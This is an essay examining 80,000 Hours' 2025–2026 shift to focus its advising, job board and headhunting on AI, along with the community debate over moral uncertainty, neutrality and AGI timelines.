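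In the sample conversation on the September page, a biology graduate asks what to do next, and the chatbot suggests biosecurity. When the graduate asks whether that is the only option, the chatbot says no and asks which problems the graduate thinks are most important. In the November sample, the user manages software teams and wants to reduce risks from AI. These samples are advertisements, so they are better evidence of whom 80,000 Hours hopes to attract than of how the chatbot usually behaves.

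The chatbot partly makes up for the higher bar, since it can talk to thousands of people at little extra cost. But it can't easily replace advisers' introductions to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. 80,000 Hours says its advisers made more than 1,500 of these in 2025. Early-career readers may therefore get plenty of advice but less access to people who could hire them.

### Does advising work?

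The organisation reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. Together with the steady usefulness ratings, these figures suggest that people like the calls. They don't show how many people changed jobs, or how many would have changed their plans anyway, since many apply because they are already thinking of leaving their job.

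80,000 Hours could learn much more from a comparison. For example, it could offer calls to a random selection of the applicants who only just met its bar, then ask both those selected and the rest what they were doing two years later. This would deny calls to some people it wanted to help, but it already turns away most applicants. Its May advertisement listed studies of "whether advising is working" among the projects a new adviser might take on.

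### How the job board chooses and ranks jobs

The job board lists publicly advertised vacancies. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, and also hear about jobs from experts, colleagues and readers. They usually spend less than a minute assessing a job if they know the organisation and the type of job, but they take longer over unfamiliar cases and sometimes ask an outside expert. Jobs can qualify for their direct effect or as training. 80,000 Hours says that by listing a job it endorses the job but not the employer, and that readers should treat a job's absence from the board as neutral.

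The job board already favoured the organisation's priority problems in 2020. Todd said that about 20% of the time spent on it went to other problems, although it listed a significant number of jobs in global health and factory farming.

After the announcement, Barnes, who manages the job board, began to spend less time on global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours would rely more on outside evaluators to identify good employers in these areas. In global health, it could use recommendations from GiveWell, which researches the cost-effectiveness of charities. It could also draw on Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start new charities. This is an efficient way to find established organisations, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might miss less established ones.

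Staff also made AI jobs easier to notice. They added tags to highlight particular jobs and refocused the list of employers on those helping AGI go well, including some in biosecurity. In August 2026 the list included Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Epoch AI.

The job board orders jobs partly by staff ratings. Its "Recent Ranked" setting scores each job as 1,000 × (rating + 1) / d^1.8, where d is a count of working days since publication. A job's score when d is 10 is about a 63rd of its score when d is 1. The "Ranked" setting uses an exponent of 1.1, so the score falls only to about a 13th and a highly rated job stays near the top for longer. Readers can also sort jobs by closing date. In late 2025 the team tested other ranking methods and found that the existing one performed best.

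The present mix of jobs is hard to establish. 80,000 Hours warns that the number in each area fluctuates and doesn't show how important it considers the area. Data from the board include 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. That is roughly a quarter of the total, since the board lists about 5,000 jobs a year, though the share may have been higher towards the end. Barnes's figures for biosecurity jobs posted in 2025 add up to 287, or about 6% of a normal year's listings. The rest include jobs in other causes and many that are mainly useful as training. All these figures predate the largest change to the board.

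### The July 2026 change

In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes announced that the board would no longer list mid-career or senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. Since Claude Opus 4.5, AI had improved faster than Barnes expected. Barnes now thought transformative AI was quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040, and considered a plateau very unlikely. Barnes called the situation "all-hands-on-deck" and argued that experienced people would do significantly more good, on average, in jobs related to transformative AI.

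In March 2025, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman kept such jobs on the board because listing them took little time. That was still true in 2026, but Barnes removed the senior jobs because the team no longer thought they were among the best options for its users. Barnes said the team would rather act on this belief than keep the jobs out of habit or obligation.

Barnes answered several objections. One was that some people are better suited to other causes. Barnes replied that suitability usually depends on the type of work, since every area needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is convincing for a finance director but less so for a malaria researcher or a vet, whose most valuable knowledge may be of little use in an AI policy institute. Another objection was that other causes are much more tractable. Barnes accepted this but did not think it outweighed the urgency and importance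 of AI.

The board still lists entry-level and junior jobs in the three areas, and Barnes planned to relax the criteria for these slightly. The team values them mainly as training, and hopes that people who take them will later work on transformative AI. For example, some charities place unusual emphasis on judging probabilities well, a skill that is also useful in AI work. The employers are presumably hiring for the health or welfare work itself. The plan also depends on people having time to switch to AI. If transformative AI arrived in five years, a graduate who spent three of them at an animal charity would have only two left, but they would have much longer if it arrived in the late 2030s.

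Barnes did not change the selection of jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or macrostrategy (research into the largest questions about humanity's future).

About 88% of the board's users since the 2025 announcement had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% about equally on both. Barnes used these figures to argue that the change would not greatly reduce the audience. They support that prediction reasonably well but are weaker evidence of what users would have wanted from a broader board, because the team had already made AI jobs more prominent and people looking for other work may have gone elsewhere.

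### What employers said about the job board

In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported a survey of 91 organisations. It learned of about 181 new placements attributable to its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. Employers' median satisfaction with the board as a source of applicants was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, but they received more low-quality applicants from it.

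80,000 Hours had previously known of 142 people who found opportunities through the board in 2024, and believed the true number of placements could be up to three times what it had tracked. The new total isn't directly comparable, because the survey also helped the organisation find older placements. Both counts include fellowships and volunteer positions as well as jobs.

The survey is good evidence that many employers find useful candidates through the board. The 20.8% figure is less certain, because fewer than half of the organisations gave usable answers, and those that benefited most may have been more likely to reply. If the other 46 had found no top candidates through the board, the average across all 91 would be about 10%, counting each organisation equally. Employers also can't easily know whether an applicant would have seen the vacancy elsewhere. To measure how much difference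 the board made, 80,000 Hours would have to ask applicants about this, and ask employers how good their second choice was.

### How a headhunting search works

Headhunting has changed more than the other two services, mainly because of automation. 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from August 2026, describes the usual process:

1. A hiring manager describes the job and the kind of person needed.
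2. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people and produces a first list.
3. A headhunter talks to the manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads the manager's comments on the list.
4. The headhunter uses Claude to write and adjust criteria for judging candidates.
5. The headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300 people, adds any other promising ones, and sends the best to the manager.
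6. The manager contacts some of them and invites them to apply or to suggest someone else.

Each search now takes a headhunter two to five hours, about as long as it did before automation. In April 2025 the team tried to automate most of this work. A manager filled in a form, an AI system produced a list of candidates, and a person spent about five minutes checking it. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous record of 47, but was unsure how well these lists compared with those made by people.

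By the end of the year the team had decided to focus on searches that people carry out with help from AI. It thought a few excellent searches for the most important organisations were worth more than many good ones, and that headhunters would learn how to improve the automated version. The number of searches still kept growing. In the second quarter of 2026 the team completed 187 searches for 79 organisations, 51% more than in the first quarter, and hiring managers contacted its candidates more than 2,000 times. The main limit in mid-2025 had been the number of useful jobs to fill, but a year later the team was receiving more requests than it could handle.

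### Why speed matters

Short timelines strengthen the case for headhunting because it can lead to a new hire within months. Suppose that people's work on AI risk matters only until AGI arrives. If AGI is four years away, someone who starts work in six months will contribute for 3.5 years, while a student who needs three years of training will contribute for one. If AGI is 14 years away, they will contribute for 13.5 and 11 years, a difference of only about 23%.

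This assumes that neither person would have done the work without help. If a headhunter finds a job for someone who would have found a similar one six months later, the gain is valuable but limited to six months of work.

### What counts as a placement?

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported 491 searches and 24 known placements in which the search had some counterfactual effect. The search count seems to include some from after June 2025, since the totals for 2023 and 2024 leave 264 for 2025, and at most 147 of these took place in the first half of the year. There was about one known placement for every 20 searches, so even if every search had taken five hours, each placement would have taken roughly 100 hours of headhunters' time. That time is well spent if the person hired does much better work than whoever would otherwise have been hired. Some recent searches had probably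 not yet led to a hire, so the true placement rate may be higher.

80,000 Hours said that in 15 cases from 2025, people took jobs that otherwise probably wouldn't have been filled. Its evidence was that the employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by another route. This shows that the search introduced them, but not that the job would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired someone else.

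The difference can be large. For example, a search might lead an employer to hire Ana, who would do 100 units of good in the job, instead of Ben, who would have done 90. Without the job, Ana would do 60 units elsewhere and Ben 50.

| | With the search | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben was available | Ana in the job (100) + Ben elsewhere (50) = 150 | Ben in the job (90) + Ana elsewhere (60) = 150 | 0 |
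| Nobody else was suitable | Ana in the job = 100 | Ana elsewhere = 60 | 40 |

80,000 Hours would count one placement in both cases. Which case is more typical depends on how many suitable people employers can already find. A commenter on a forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, argued that employers could be selective because they had plenty of applicants, and that truly urgent organisations would hire less polished people and train them. Barnes thought many applicants had excellent credentials but lacked the skills or knowledge of the field that a job required, and said that organisations could not always manage more people. A well-targeted search can add a lot if Barnes is right about skills, but if the main shortage is of managers, finding another candidate may only change who gets the job.

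De Santis reported that the service helped to place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. "Helped to place" is a looser description than the review's, so subtracting the earlier figure would not give the number of new counterfactual placements.

80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from that month, estimates that the person an employer eventually hires has about a one-in-six chance of being on the list the team sends. About half of those hired were never in the database. The remaining third were in it, but the headhunters didn't send their names. Better searching of the existing database alone could therefore raise the success rate from one in six to at most one in two. For the most important searches, close to two-thirds of those hired were missing from the database, so the limit would be only slightly above one in three.

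If employers filled all 187 jobs from the second quarter, about 31 of the people hired would have been on the team's lists. That is large compared with the roughly 40 placements the service had recorded since the start of 2025. Slow hiring by some employers and the service's rapid growth may partly explain the difference, but some people on its lists had probably also applied by themselves or were already known to the employer. 80,000 Hours tries to allow for this by also counting "strong new leads", who are only those people a manager contacted and had not already known about. It recorded 647 of these in the last quarter of 2025.

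The team wants to fill the gaps in its database partly through agreements with fellowships and training programmes. People interested in reducing AI risk can also add their own details through the job board's user portal, which has replaced an earlier form, *Fill out this census*. The advertised role includes tracking where the information came from and what permission people gave. Better data would help the headhunters find people employers don't already know, whose placements are the most likely to make a difference.

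## Why did people object to a single focus?

Many critics of the new strategy thought AI was one of the world's most important problems, and some worked on it full time. They objected to a general careers service putting nearly all its new effort into one cause. Most of the criticism appeared in March 2025 in the comments on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, and staff answered much of it within a day.

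Forum users can vote on posts and comments, and by early April the announcement had a score of 228, higher than any comment. The highest-rated comment, with 185, was from Rockwell, who wanted a separate organisation for AI. zdgroff's objection about moral uncertainty came second, with 158. These scores measure support among the thread's readers, not across the effective altruism movement. Early comments also had longer to collect votes, so the score of 7 for Jakob Lohmar's comment, posted two days after the announcement, is weak evidence against his argument.

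### Moral uncertainty and "fanatical" reasoning

zdgroff worked on AI and was mostly persuaded of longtermism, but was still disappointed by the announcement. The objection was about moral uncertainty, which means not knowing what matters morally or how much. zdgroff argued that people who put existential risk first seem to need longtermism, and potentially "fanatical" views as well. An organisation that attracts people through a general interest in doing good should therefore give some weight to causes that need neither.

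In this debate, fanaticism means letting a very unlikely possibility settle a decision because so much would be at stake if it were true. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, discusses an example from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation might support 10⁵² human lives, and supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth far more than a billion lives, since 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. Tarsney thinks even hardened utilitarians may find this troubling.

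The unlikely possibility can also be a moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes fanaticism as giving too much weight to the stakes under each theory and too little to the chance that the theory is right. Suppose someone is 99% sure that only people alive today matter and gives a 1% chance to the view that all future generations matter too.

| Invented value of each job | Only present people matter (99%) | Future generations matter too (1%) | Average |
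|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing malaria | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reducing AI risk | 5 | 10,000 | about 105 |

This person is almost certain of a view that favours the malaria job, but the average strongly favours the AI job. The average would keep favouring the AI job until their confidence in the second view fell below about 0.05%. A rule that compares the median values would pick the malaria job, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* finds that such a rule avoids fanaticism completely. But if the two jobs were equally good on the first view, it would be reasonable to let the second break the tie.

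Tarsney has also examined how much the case for longtermism depends on tiny probabilities. In one calculation in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that work, an attempt to improve the far future is worth over a hundred billion times as much as one that helps people now. The calculation includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the risk of some later event cancelling the benefits is no more than one in a million each year. It also includes a one-in-a-million chance that the average star will one day support 10²⁵ lives at a time. If these possibilities are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion. The institute therefore warns against concluding that the result vindicates longtermism.

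Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, especially if one included other lasting changes to humanity's future, though one might still need to care somewhat about future beings. zdgroff found this reasonable and disagreed only mildly, thinking the worry about fanaticism was plausible enough that an organisation that began with a general focus should not overwhelmingly prioritise AGI. Both thought AI risk was probably the most pressing problem, and they mainly disagreed about how far an organisation should hedge against being wrong.

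Koehler's reply is convincing about the size of the danger. Even the sceptical superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is far above one in a billion. One person's effect on that danger may be tiny, but the same is true of one vote in an election, and people don't usually call voting fanatical. Moral uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because better evidence about AI can't settle how much weight to give to people who don't exist yet.

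zdgroff also appealed to rules of thumb, which are useful when a long chain of reasoning might contain a mistake. The organisation's own profile of factory farming said it might be the greatest moral mistake humanity is currently making, and zdgroff thought this deserved some weight whatever the calculations favoured. Messinger agreed that rules of thumb mattered but wanted organisations to act on their beliefs and not miss "the biggest thing currently happening". Messinger acknowledged that the decision could still be a mistake if it put off useful people, if AI risk was smaller than staff thought, or if it damaged the intellectual life of effective altruism.

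### Caring about existential risk and ranking it first

Another commenter, Robi Rahman, objected that people don't need longtermism to worry about existential risk, because the possibility that AI might soon kill them and everyone they know is reason enough. Michael Dickens agreed, but replied that making existential risk the top priority probably requires "longtermism or something like it". He thought that work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term, and that the charities recommended by GiveWell probably did too.

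The distinction matters because 80,000 Hours had to compare AI with other causes, which took more than showing that AI was dangerous. A rough calculation shows how the comparison might go for someone who counts only people alive today. With about eight billion people, a 0.38% risk of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. The numbers below are for a case in which 10,000 more people work on the problem.

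| Invented effect of the 10,000 extra people | Expected lives saved per person, at 0.38% risk | At 3% risk, the AI experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They cut the risk by a tenth | about 300 | about 2,400 |
| They cut it by a thousandth | about 3 | about 24 |

If AI work is at all tractable, it could be an excellent career even by this narrow standard. But it might also do less good than an excellent career in global health, and nobody can measure the effect on extinction risk well enough to know which does more. Counting future generations greatly increases the estimated value of AI work and usually makes less difference to that of malaria work, which is why Dickens thought the ranking depended on whether they were counted. The calculation leaves out animals, whose numbers would strengthen the case for work on factory farming.

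Greg Colbourn disputed Dickens's comparison with GiveWell's charities. He suggested that campaigning for a pause in AI development might delay AGI at a cost of a few billion dollars per year of delay, or about $1 for each year of healthy life. A one-year delay would give eight billion people about eight billion more years of life, so the estimate holds if AGI would otherwise kill almost everyone and the campaign would reliably succeed. The cost per year of life rises quickly if either is less likely.

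### Could making AI safer do harm?

Maxtandy, who also doubted the forecasts, worried that hundreds of trillions of animals might suffer if people kept control of an extremely capable AI and still wanted meat from animals. Better substitutes might not prevent this, since some people might always prefer real meat. Maxtandy thought that civilisation probably did more harm than good once farmed animals were counted, so helping it survive and expand could make things worse. Maxtandy therefore thought it would be better to promote a wider range of careers.

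Fenwick replied that the new strategy covered the risk of harmful values becoming locked in, but had no settled view on how tractable such work was. This answers part of the objection, but someone who shares Maxtandy's concern might still do more good by influencing how AI developers and governments treat animals than by working only on human control of AI.

Maxtandy then argued that the effects of most work on AGI were "basically chaotic", because people would miss important facts and get crucial details wrong. To Maxtandy, progress in familiar causes seemed safer, and might even improve the values that AI learned from people. Fenwick replied that explaining the main problems to people who could help was better on average than not doing so, even though it might sometimes backfire. Fenwick added that halving malaria deaths in a year would save a great many lives but would not noticeably make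 AGI safer. Fenwick was probably right about malaria, but campaigns that change how people think about animals are more directly connected to the values AI might learn.

### Why not start a separate organisation?

Rockwell found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" that the old 80,000 Hours would no longer exist. Rockwell wanted the organisation to launch its AI work under another name and keep at least a lean version of the broad service. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building its advice, reputation and search rankings, which smaller projects could not quickly replace.

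Rockwell also thought a broad service might be useful if transformative AI was only five years away. The world would need experts in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work straight away, including those who didn't believe in short timelines. Fenwick mostly agreed, and added that such experts might benefit from advice on how short timelines affected their work.

Håkon Harnes similarly proposed a separate AI brand, and worried that a site with old articles on many causes and new ones on AI would confuse readers. Harnes and others also feared that fewer people would discover effective altruism.

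The staff gave three main reasons for changing the existing organisation:

- **Urgency.** Koehler said that setting up something new would take a lot of work and time. Another commenter, Simon Newstead, pointed out that a new brand might need years to build an audience.
- **Staff time.** For Fenwick, the key decision was what to do with the staff, website and contacts the organisation already had. A new name would not give it any more writers.
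- **Honesty.** Fenwick said that staff would have to make the existing website reflect how urgent they thought AI was, whether or not they launched another site.

The point about honesty doesn't rule out a small team for other causes. The argument about staff time counts against one, but how strongly depends on the team's size. Three people would have been about 8% of the organisation's 2024 staff, but a much larger share of its writers and researchers, whom it was short of. Staff did not say in the thread what resources a lean version would need.

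Rebecca Herbst suggested handing the work on other causes to a new or existing organisation. Fenwick said that 80,000 Hours had considered this and might still do some version of it. But it had no separate department for other causes to hand over, because the same staff, articles and services covered all causes.

The commenter calebp thought a new AI organisation could have damaged 80,000 Hours, which would have kept its name but become very different if most of its senior staff had left to join the new one. Rockwell's plan therefore needed people willing to stay and run a broad service, but many of the staff wanted to work on AI.

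A narrower dispute concerned the name and the home page. Romain Barbe had found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours while looking for career advice, and would have skipped a site about AI. Barbe later translated its career guide into French and gave more to AI than to any other cause, so the general brand brought AI support that a specialised one would have lost. Koehler replied that the organisation planned to keep its cause-neutral branding while making its focus on AGI much clearer, and would test different versions with users. Another commenter, David Reinstein, thought a clearer AI brand might help other organisations, because people would stop assuming that 80,000 Hours already covered careers in global health.

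### The case for an adviser across causes

Lohmar and Jason used arguments of the same form to reach opposite conclusions.

| | Lohmar | Jason |
|---|---|---|
| What is needed | At least one organisation in effective altruism that gives career advice across causes | At least one that gives career advice on AI risk, and does it well now |
| Why 80,000 Hours should provide it | Its experience, reputation and existing material | Its experienced staff, who could do this sooner than anyone else |
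| Conclusion | It should keep advising across causes | It should focus on AI |

Jason did not claim that the second argument refuted the first. Even if both services should exist and 80,000 Hours would be the best provider of each, it would have to choose between them because its staff could not do both well. He proposed asking which gap somebody else could fill more easily and which would do more harm over the next one to three years.

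Lohmar accepted that this was the right comparison, but thought the organisation's history and brand made it better suited to the general role. Jason thought others could fill that role, and argued that an organisation has a greater duty to serve everyone when it controls something nobody else can easily provide, such as the Effective Altruism Forum or a university group. Career advice was different because Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered it. Jason still wished 80,000 Hours had given more notice.

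On this argument, the choice depends largely on how quickly other organisations could grow. A good reputation takes years to build, which supports Lohmar's position. But if AGI might arrive within five years, a three-year delay in AI advice would use up most of that time, while a similar delay in general advice would probably do less lasting harm.

Larks, another commenter, objected to Lohmar's idea of neutrality, arguing that 80,000 Hours could be neutral without covering every possible cause and had never covered opera, beach cleaning or most others. Lohmar was largely persuaded, and said the announcement would have been clearer if it had opened with the organisation's new beliefs about careers instead of a change of strategy. Larks's argument shows that 80,000 Hours wasn't inconsistent, but people who aren't convinced by its evidence may still need advice from somebody.

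### Whose idea of doing good?

Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought it was defensible to call AGI by far the most important issue, but did not hold that view. Plaut praised 80,000 Hours for acting on its convictions, announcing the change openly and answering its critics. But to Plaut, the decision felt like a step away from the idea that effective altruism is a question about how to do the most good, with no fixed answer.

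Plaut asked whether 80,000 Hours now aimed to help people do the most good according to their own views or the organisation's. Suppose a vet cares most about farmed animals. An adviser following the vet's views would look for the best job in animal welfare, while one following the organisation's views might try to interest the vet in AI or give the appointment to someone else. The second approach does more good if the organisation is right about AI, but Plaut thought it could overlook the value of a community whose members reason for themselves.

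Plaut also found it strange that a small group of staff had made a decision that might change the whole movement, especially if most of its members did not share their view of AGI. Staff do not appear to have answered Plaut in the thread, but Koehler's other statements suggest their answer. Koehler had written in 2023 that 80,000 Hours followed its own best guesses where they differed from those of the wider community. In reply to zdgroff, Koehler said that its main commitment was to help people find careers with as much positive impact as possible, which meant encouraging more of them to consider AI.

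Jason described a range of approaches to career advice, from counselling centred on the client to recruitment for a cause. 80,000 Hours had never been purely a counsellor, but Jason thought it was moving from something like shared decision-making between doctor and patient towards steering people towards the jobs it considered best. Neel Nanda thought that if the organisation had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was far better to say so than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Jason replied that an adviser can hold strong personal views and still help a client explore alternatives, as many therapists do.

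The Centre for Effective Altruism planned to continue its "principles-first" approach of promoting effective altruism's way of choosing among causes without committing to a single cause. Oscar Howie, chief of staff to its chief executive, said the two organisations might disagree about particulars, but that 80,000 Hours was also applying those principles.

### Had 80,000 Hours declared the analysis finished?

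In May 2025, Matt Reardon made a sharper version of this criticism in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. He thought that comparing causes was the core of effective altruism, and that the main purpose of 80,000 Hours was to give practical help with that comparison. By focusing on AI, he wrote, the organization was "effectively saying the analysis is done".

Some people defended such changes as more honest, because effective altruists had long measured their success by how many people went into AI work. Reardon thought this defence was circular. If the real aim was to do the most good, it still mattered how people chose a cause. Someone's skills and motivation might mean they would do more good working on animals, and a newcomer might find a mistake in the case for AI.

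Reardon also worried that people would lose sight of why they had chosen AI. "AI safety" can include making chatbots less racist or preventing small frauds, which are unlikely to have much effect on humanity's long-run future. Organisations might take up such work to gain influence, intending to return to the largest risks later, and then forget. Reardon compared them to politicians who begin with ideals and make one compromise after another. As a safeguard, people working on AI could regularly compare their project with something as real and terrible as factory farming, and explain why theirs mattered more. Reardon did not think the movement had reached a crisis.

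Koehler shared several of these worries but rejected the description of 80,000 Hours, arguing that every organisation needs a practical aim that stands in for doing good. For 80,000 Hours, that aim had been career changes in general and was now helping people work on making AGI go well. Koehler held that the organisation's relationship to the underlying goal had not changed, and said the analysis was "not done".

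As evidence, Koehler said that Bowerman had recently spent several weeks helping to decide which AI problems deserved most attention, and that staff argued about how to compare AI systems that escape control, coups carried out with AI, and the rights and welfare of digital minds. The website's draft strategy also aimed to teach readers to think impartially and compare the effects of different options, as well as making them aware of AI. Koehler accepted that this would make the site more complicated and drive some people away, but feared that readers would otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in its title.

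This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours was still setting priorities within AI. It doesn't show that staff were still comparing AI with malaria or factory farming, and the organisation had said it would do little or no research on careers in other causes. Reardon was therefore right that this part of the analysis had largely stopped for the time being, although Koehler personally wanted more research comparing causes.

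Reardon replied that the important choice was whether to emphasise the process or the conclusion. Many organisations were already promoting the conclusion that people should help AGI go well, and Reardon asked who would be left to teach the process if 80,000 Hours joined them. Reardon doubted that even Koehler could do both.

In a later memo, Koehler argued that work on AGI particularly needed people who had learned to think this way, because nobody yet had a reliable method to expand with more money and staff, and common sense offered little guidance on questions such as whether an AI system should have rights. This is a good reason to teach the process to people entering the field. But readers who might use it to choose another cause would get less from it without up-to-date research on the alternatives.

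William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, proposed a wider role for effective altruism later in 2025, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He suggested that the movement could help work out what social, cultural and political institutions a world with AGI would need. He argued that AGI-related problems other than technical safety and biological risks were together at least as important as those two, and that many were highly neglected. He also thought the movement seemed "intellectually adrift" and that new questions might revive it. His proposal would reopen much of the debate that Reardon missed, though mainly among causes connected with AGI.

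### Credibility if AI stalls

Koehler accepted Harnes's point that a plateau in AI could hurt the organisation's reputation. 80,000 Hours planned to reduce that risk by telling readers that fast progress was uncertain and that a career that depended on it might not work out. Messinger expected that many people would have to admit they had been wrong if AI did plateau, but did not want to hide the organisation's beliefs to protect its reputation.

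Careful wording can only partly protect 80,000 Hours from criticism. If it gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date and AGI doesn't arrive by then, the estimate may still have been reasonable, but readers may remember that the organisation rearranged its work around AGI. People who changed careers on its advice may be less forgiving. Rozendal thought this kind of worry had quietly held back the movement's work on AI.

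AI has kept improving, so a plateau has so far become a less immediate threat to the organisation's reputation. But AI could keep improving and still turn out to be fairly safe, which would mean 80,000 Hours had overestimated the danger.

### More sceptics on the podcast

A user called JWS asked the podcast team to interview more people with well-reasoned doubts about the organisation's view of AGI. JWS could remember few such guests and did not think the show had given their arguments much time or care. Outsiders might suspect that 80,000 Hours had reached a conclusion it already favoured, unless staff showed they understood the opposing case and could answer it.

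JWS also argued, on practical grounds, that people who distrust the AI safety community are unlikely to change their minds after hearing mostly from its members, and that strong critics can expose errors before listeners act on them. They suggested nine possible guests, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the AI researcher François Chollet, without endorsing all their views.

Staff do not appear to have replied to JWS. 80,000 Hours had mentioned a 2024 episode about why people disagree so much on AI risk, and its February 2026 episode on timelines set out many reasons to expect slower progress. But a sceptical guest can press inconvenient objections that a host summarising the opposing case could choose not to answer. The request would have been easy to meet, since an interview with a sceptic about AGI would count towards the 80% of episodes that the team planned to devote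 to AI.

### The people it would hurt

Nick Laing objected to the announcement's manner as well as its content. Laing thought the warm, upbeat announcement was "tone deaf" and showed almost no recognition that the decision would hurt people. The news could feel like "a kick in the teeth" to the many people who shared the principles of effective altruism but worked on global health or animal welfare and doubted the value of AI safety work. Laing suggested that 80,000 Hours acknowledge that the decision might seem to belittle their work, encourage them to continue it, and admit that 80,000 Hours might be wrong.

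Bowerman apologised the next day: "I'm really sorry this post made you sad and confused." Bowerman had also come to effective altruism through global health, and wished the post had done more to reduce the hurt. Bowerman said that 80,000 Hours' decision about where best to spend its own efforts should not make people working on other causes feel bad. Bowerman did not change the decision, and said every option involved a bet.

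Laing welcomed the apology and said it made a big difference, but still thought the post had left out some of the most important downsides. These included the loss of a leading organisation that served the whole movement, and the risk that fewer people would join the movement. The announcement mentioned that other causes would become more neglected, but said much less about the effect on people who already worked on those causes and had thought of 80,000 Hours as their organisation too.

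Koehler, who had reviewed the post before publication, said the organisation had no dedicated communications staff. Koehler had focused on making the post clear and short, but wished it had shown more of the thought behind the decision. Unlike Laing, Manuel Allgaier found the tone "clear and sober", and he liked the suggestion that others could start services for causes such as biosecurity.

Barnes had sympathised with people who felt left behind, and quoted a friend who hated "that this is the timeline we're in". Laing thought the announcement should have begun with something like this, and Bowerman agreed that it should have conveyed more of that mood. When Bowerman posted the plans for each programme two weeks later, the introduction called it "an unspeakable travesty" that so much preventable suffering and death went unaddressed.

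## Who supported the shift, and who wanted a different AI strategy?

Several commenters on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman welcomed the decision, and some of their reasons would hold even if AGI were decades away. Others agreed that AI was the central issue but wanted a different approach. Some thought the organisation should campaign against building AGI and stop encouraging people to join AI companies. Another worried about what people would do with a powerful AI under their control.

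### The supporters' reasons

Agustín Covarrubias had been "very concerned" that effective altruist organisations, particularly the bigger ones, would react too slowly as the risks from AI became more urgent. His fear was reasonable, since Metaculus forecasters had already sharply shortened their AGI timelines during 2022, but 80,000 Hours did not change its strategy until March 2025, after a long gap in its leadership.

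This argument depends heavily on short timelines. A two-year delay uses 40% of the time available if AGI is five years away, but only about 7% if it is 30 years away. The argument also favors reacting quickly to news in either direction, which fits poorly with the fairly high threshold 80,000 Hours set for changing its strategy again.

Larks called the decision a good application of cause-impartiality, because 80,000 Hours was responding to new information. The principle doesn't depend on timelines, since someone who expected AGI in 2060 could still think AI was the best problem to work on. However, it permits a single focus but doesn't justify one without evidence that one cause is better than the rest. An organisation that stops investigating careers in other causes will also find less evidence that might change its mind.

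Nick Laing thought that sending people to a service where "all roads lead to AI" felt like a bait and switch. Neel Nanda replied that he preferred open advocacy to an appearance of neutrality. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said that even before the announcement, organisers had felt uncomfortable recommending the service as a source of general advice because they knew how much it favoured AI.

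Nanda's argument would hold no matter when AGI arrives, and even if 80,000 Hours were wrong about AI, because readers can allow for a bias they know about. It is a better argument for announcing the organisation's views than for narrowing its work.

calebp thought that many critics underestimated how hard it is to run an organisation whose mission doesn't feel coherent to its own staff. calebp also expected the change to help 80,000 Hours hire people who knew a lot about AI and cared about it, even if their reasons for joining were no stronger than before. Around 20 people joined in the first half of 2026, according to an update that appears on the same page as 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*. This is what calebp predicted, but the growing public interest in AI may have helped just as much.

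The argument depends on what staff believe, so it would apply equally to an animal charity whose staff all wanted to work on farmed fish. Each person who joins because of the AI focus also makes a later return to other causes more disruptive, and staff who all share a view are less likely to notice when it has become outdated.

Another commenter, akash, had mixed feelings. akash was happy about the decision because most mainstream publications were not taking AI progress seriously, but expected it to make effective altruists who worked on other causes more dissatisfied. The lack of serious coverage was a good reason in March 2025 but has since become weaker. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over safety fears became the top story on the *Wall Street Journal*'s home page in September 2026. Dozens of politicians then called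 for new AI safety rules.

### Should it campaign to stop AGI?

Geoffrey Miller supported more emphasis on AI risk but thought it "catastrophically naive" to talk about helping the transition to AGI go well. In Miller's view, a good transition would require three things:

- researchers would have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend;
- governments would have to agree on global safety treaties and enforce them in time;
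- today's children would have to be able to survive and flourish in a world with AGI.

Miller had seen no principled argument that any of these was achievable, and thought it might take centuries to learn how to build AGI safely. If so, 80,000 Hours would be giving AI developers, politicians and the public a false sense of security. Miller wanted 80,000 Hours to advocate shutting down the push towards AGI.

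Greg Colbourn asked whether 80,000 Hours had seriously considered that a safe transition might be impossible. He wanted a significant share of resources to go towards slowing, pausing or stopping AGI, for example through a well-enforced global treaty.

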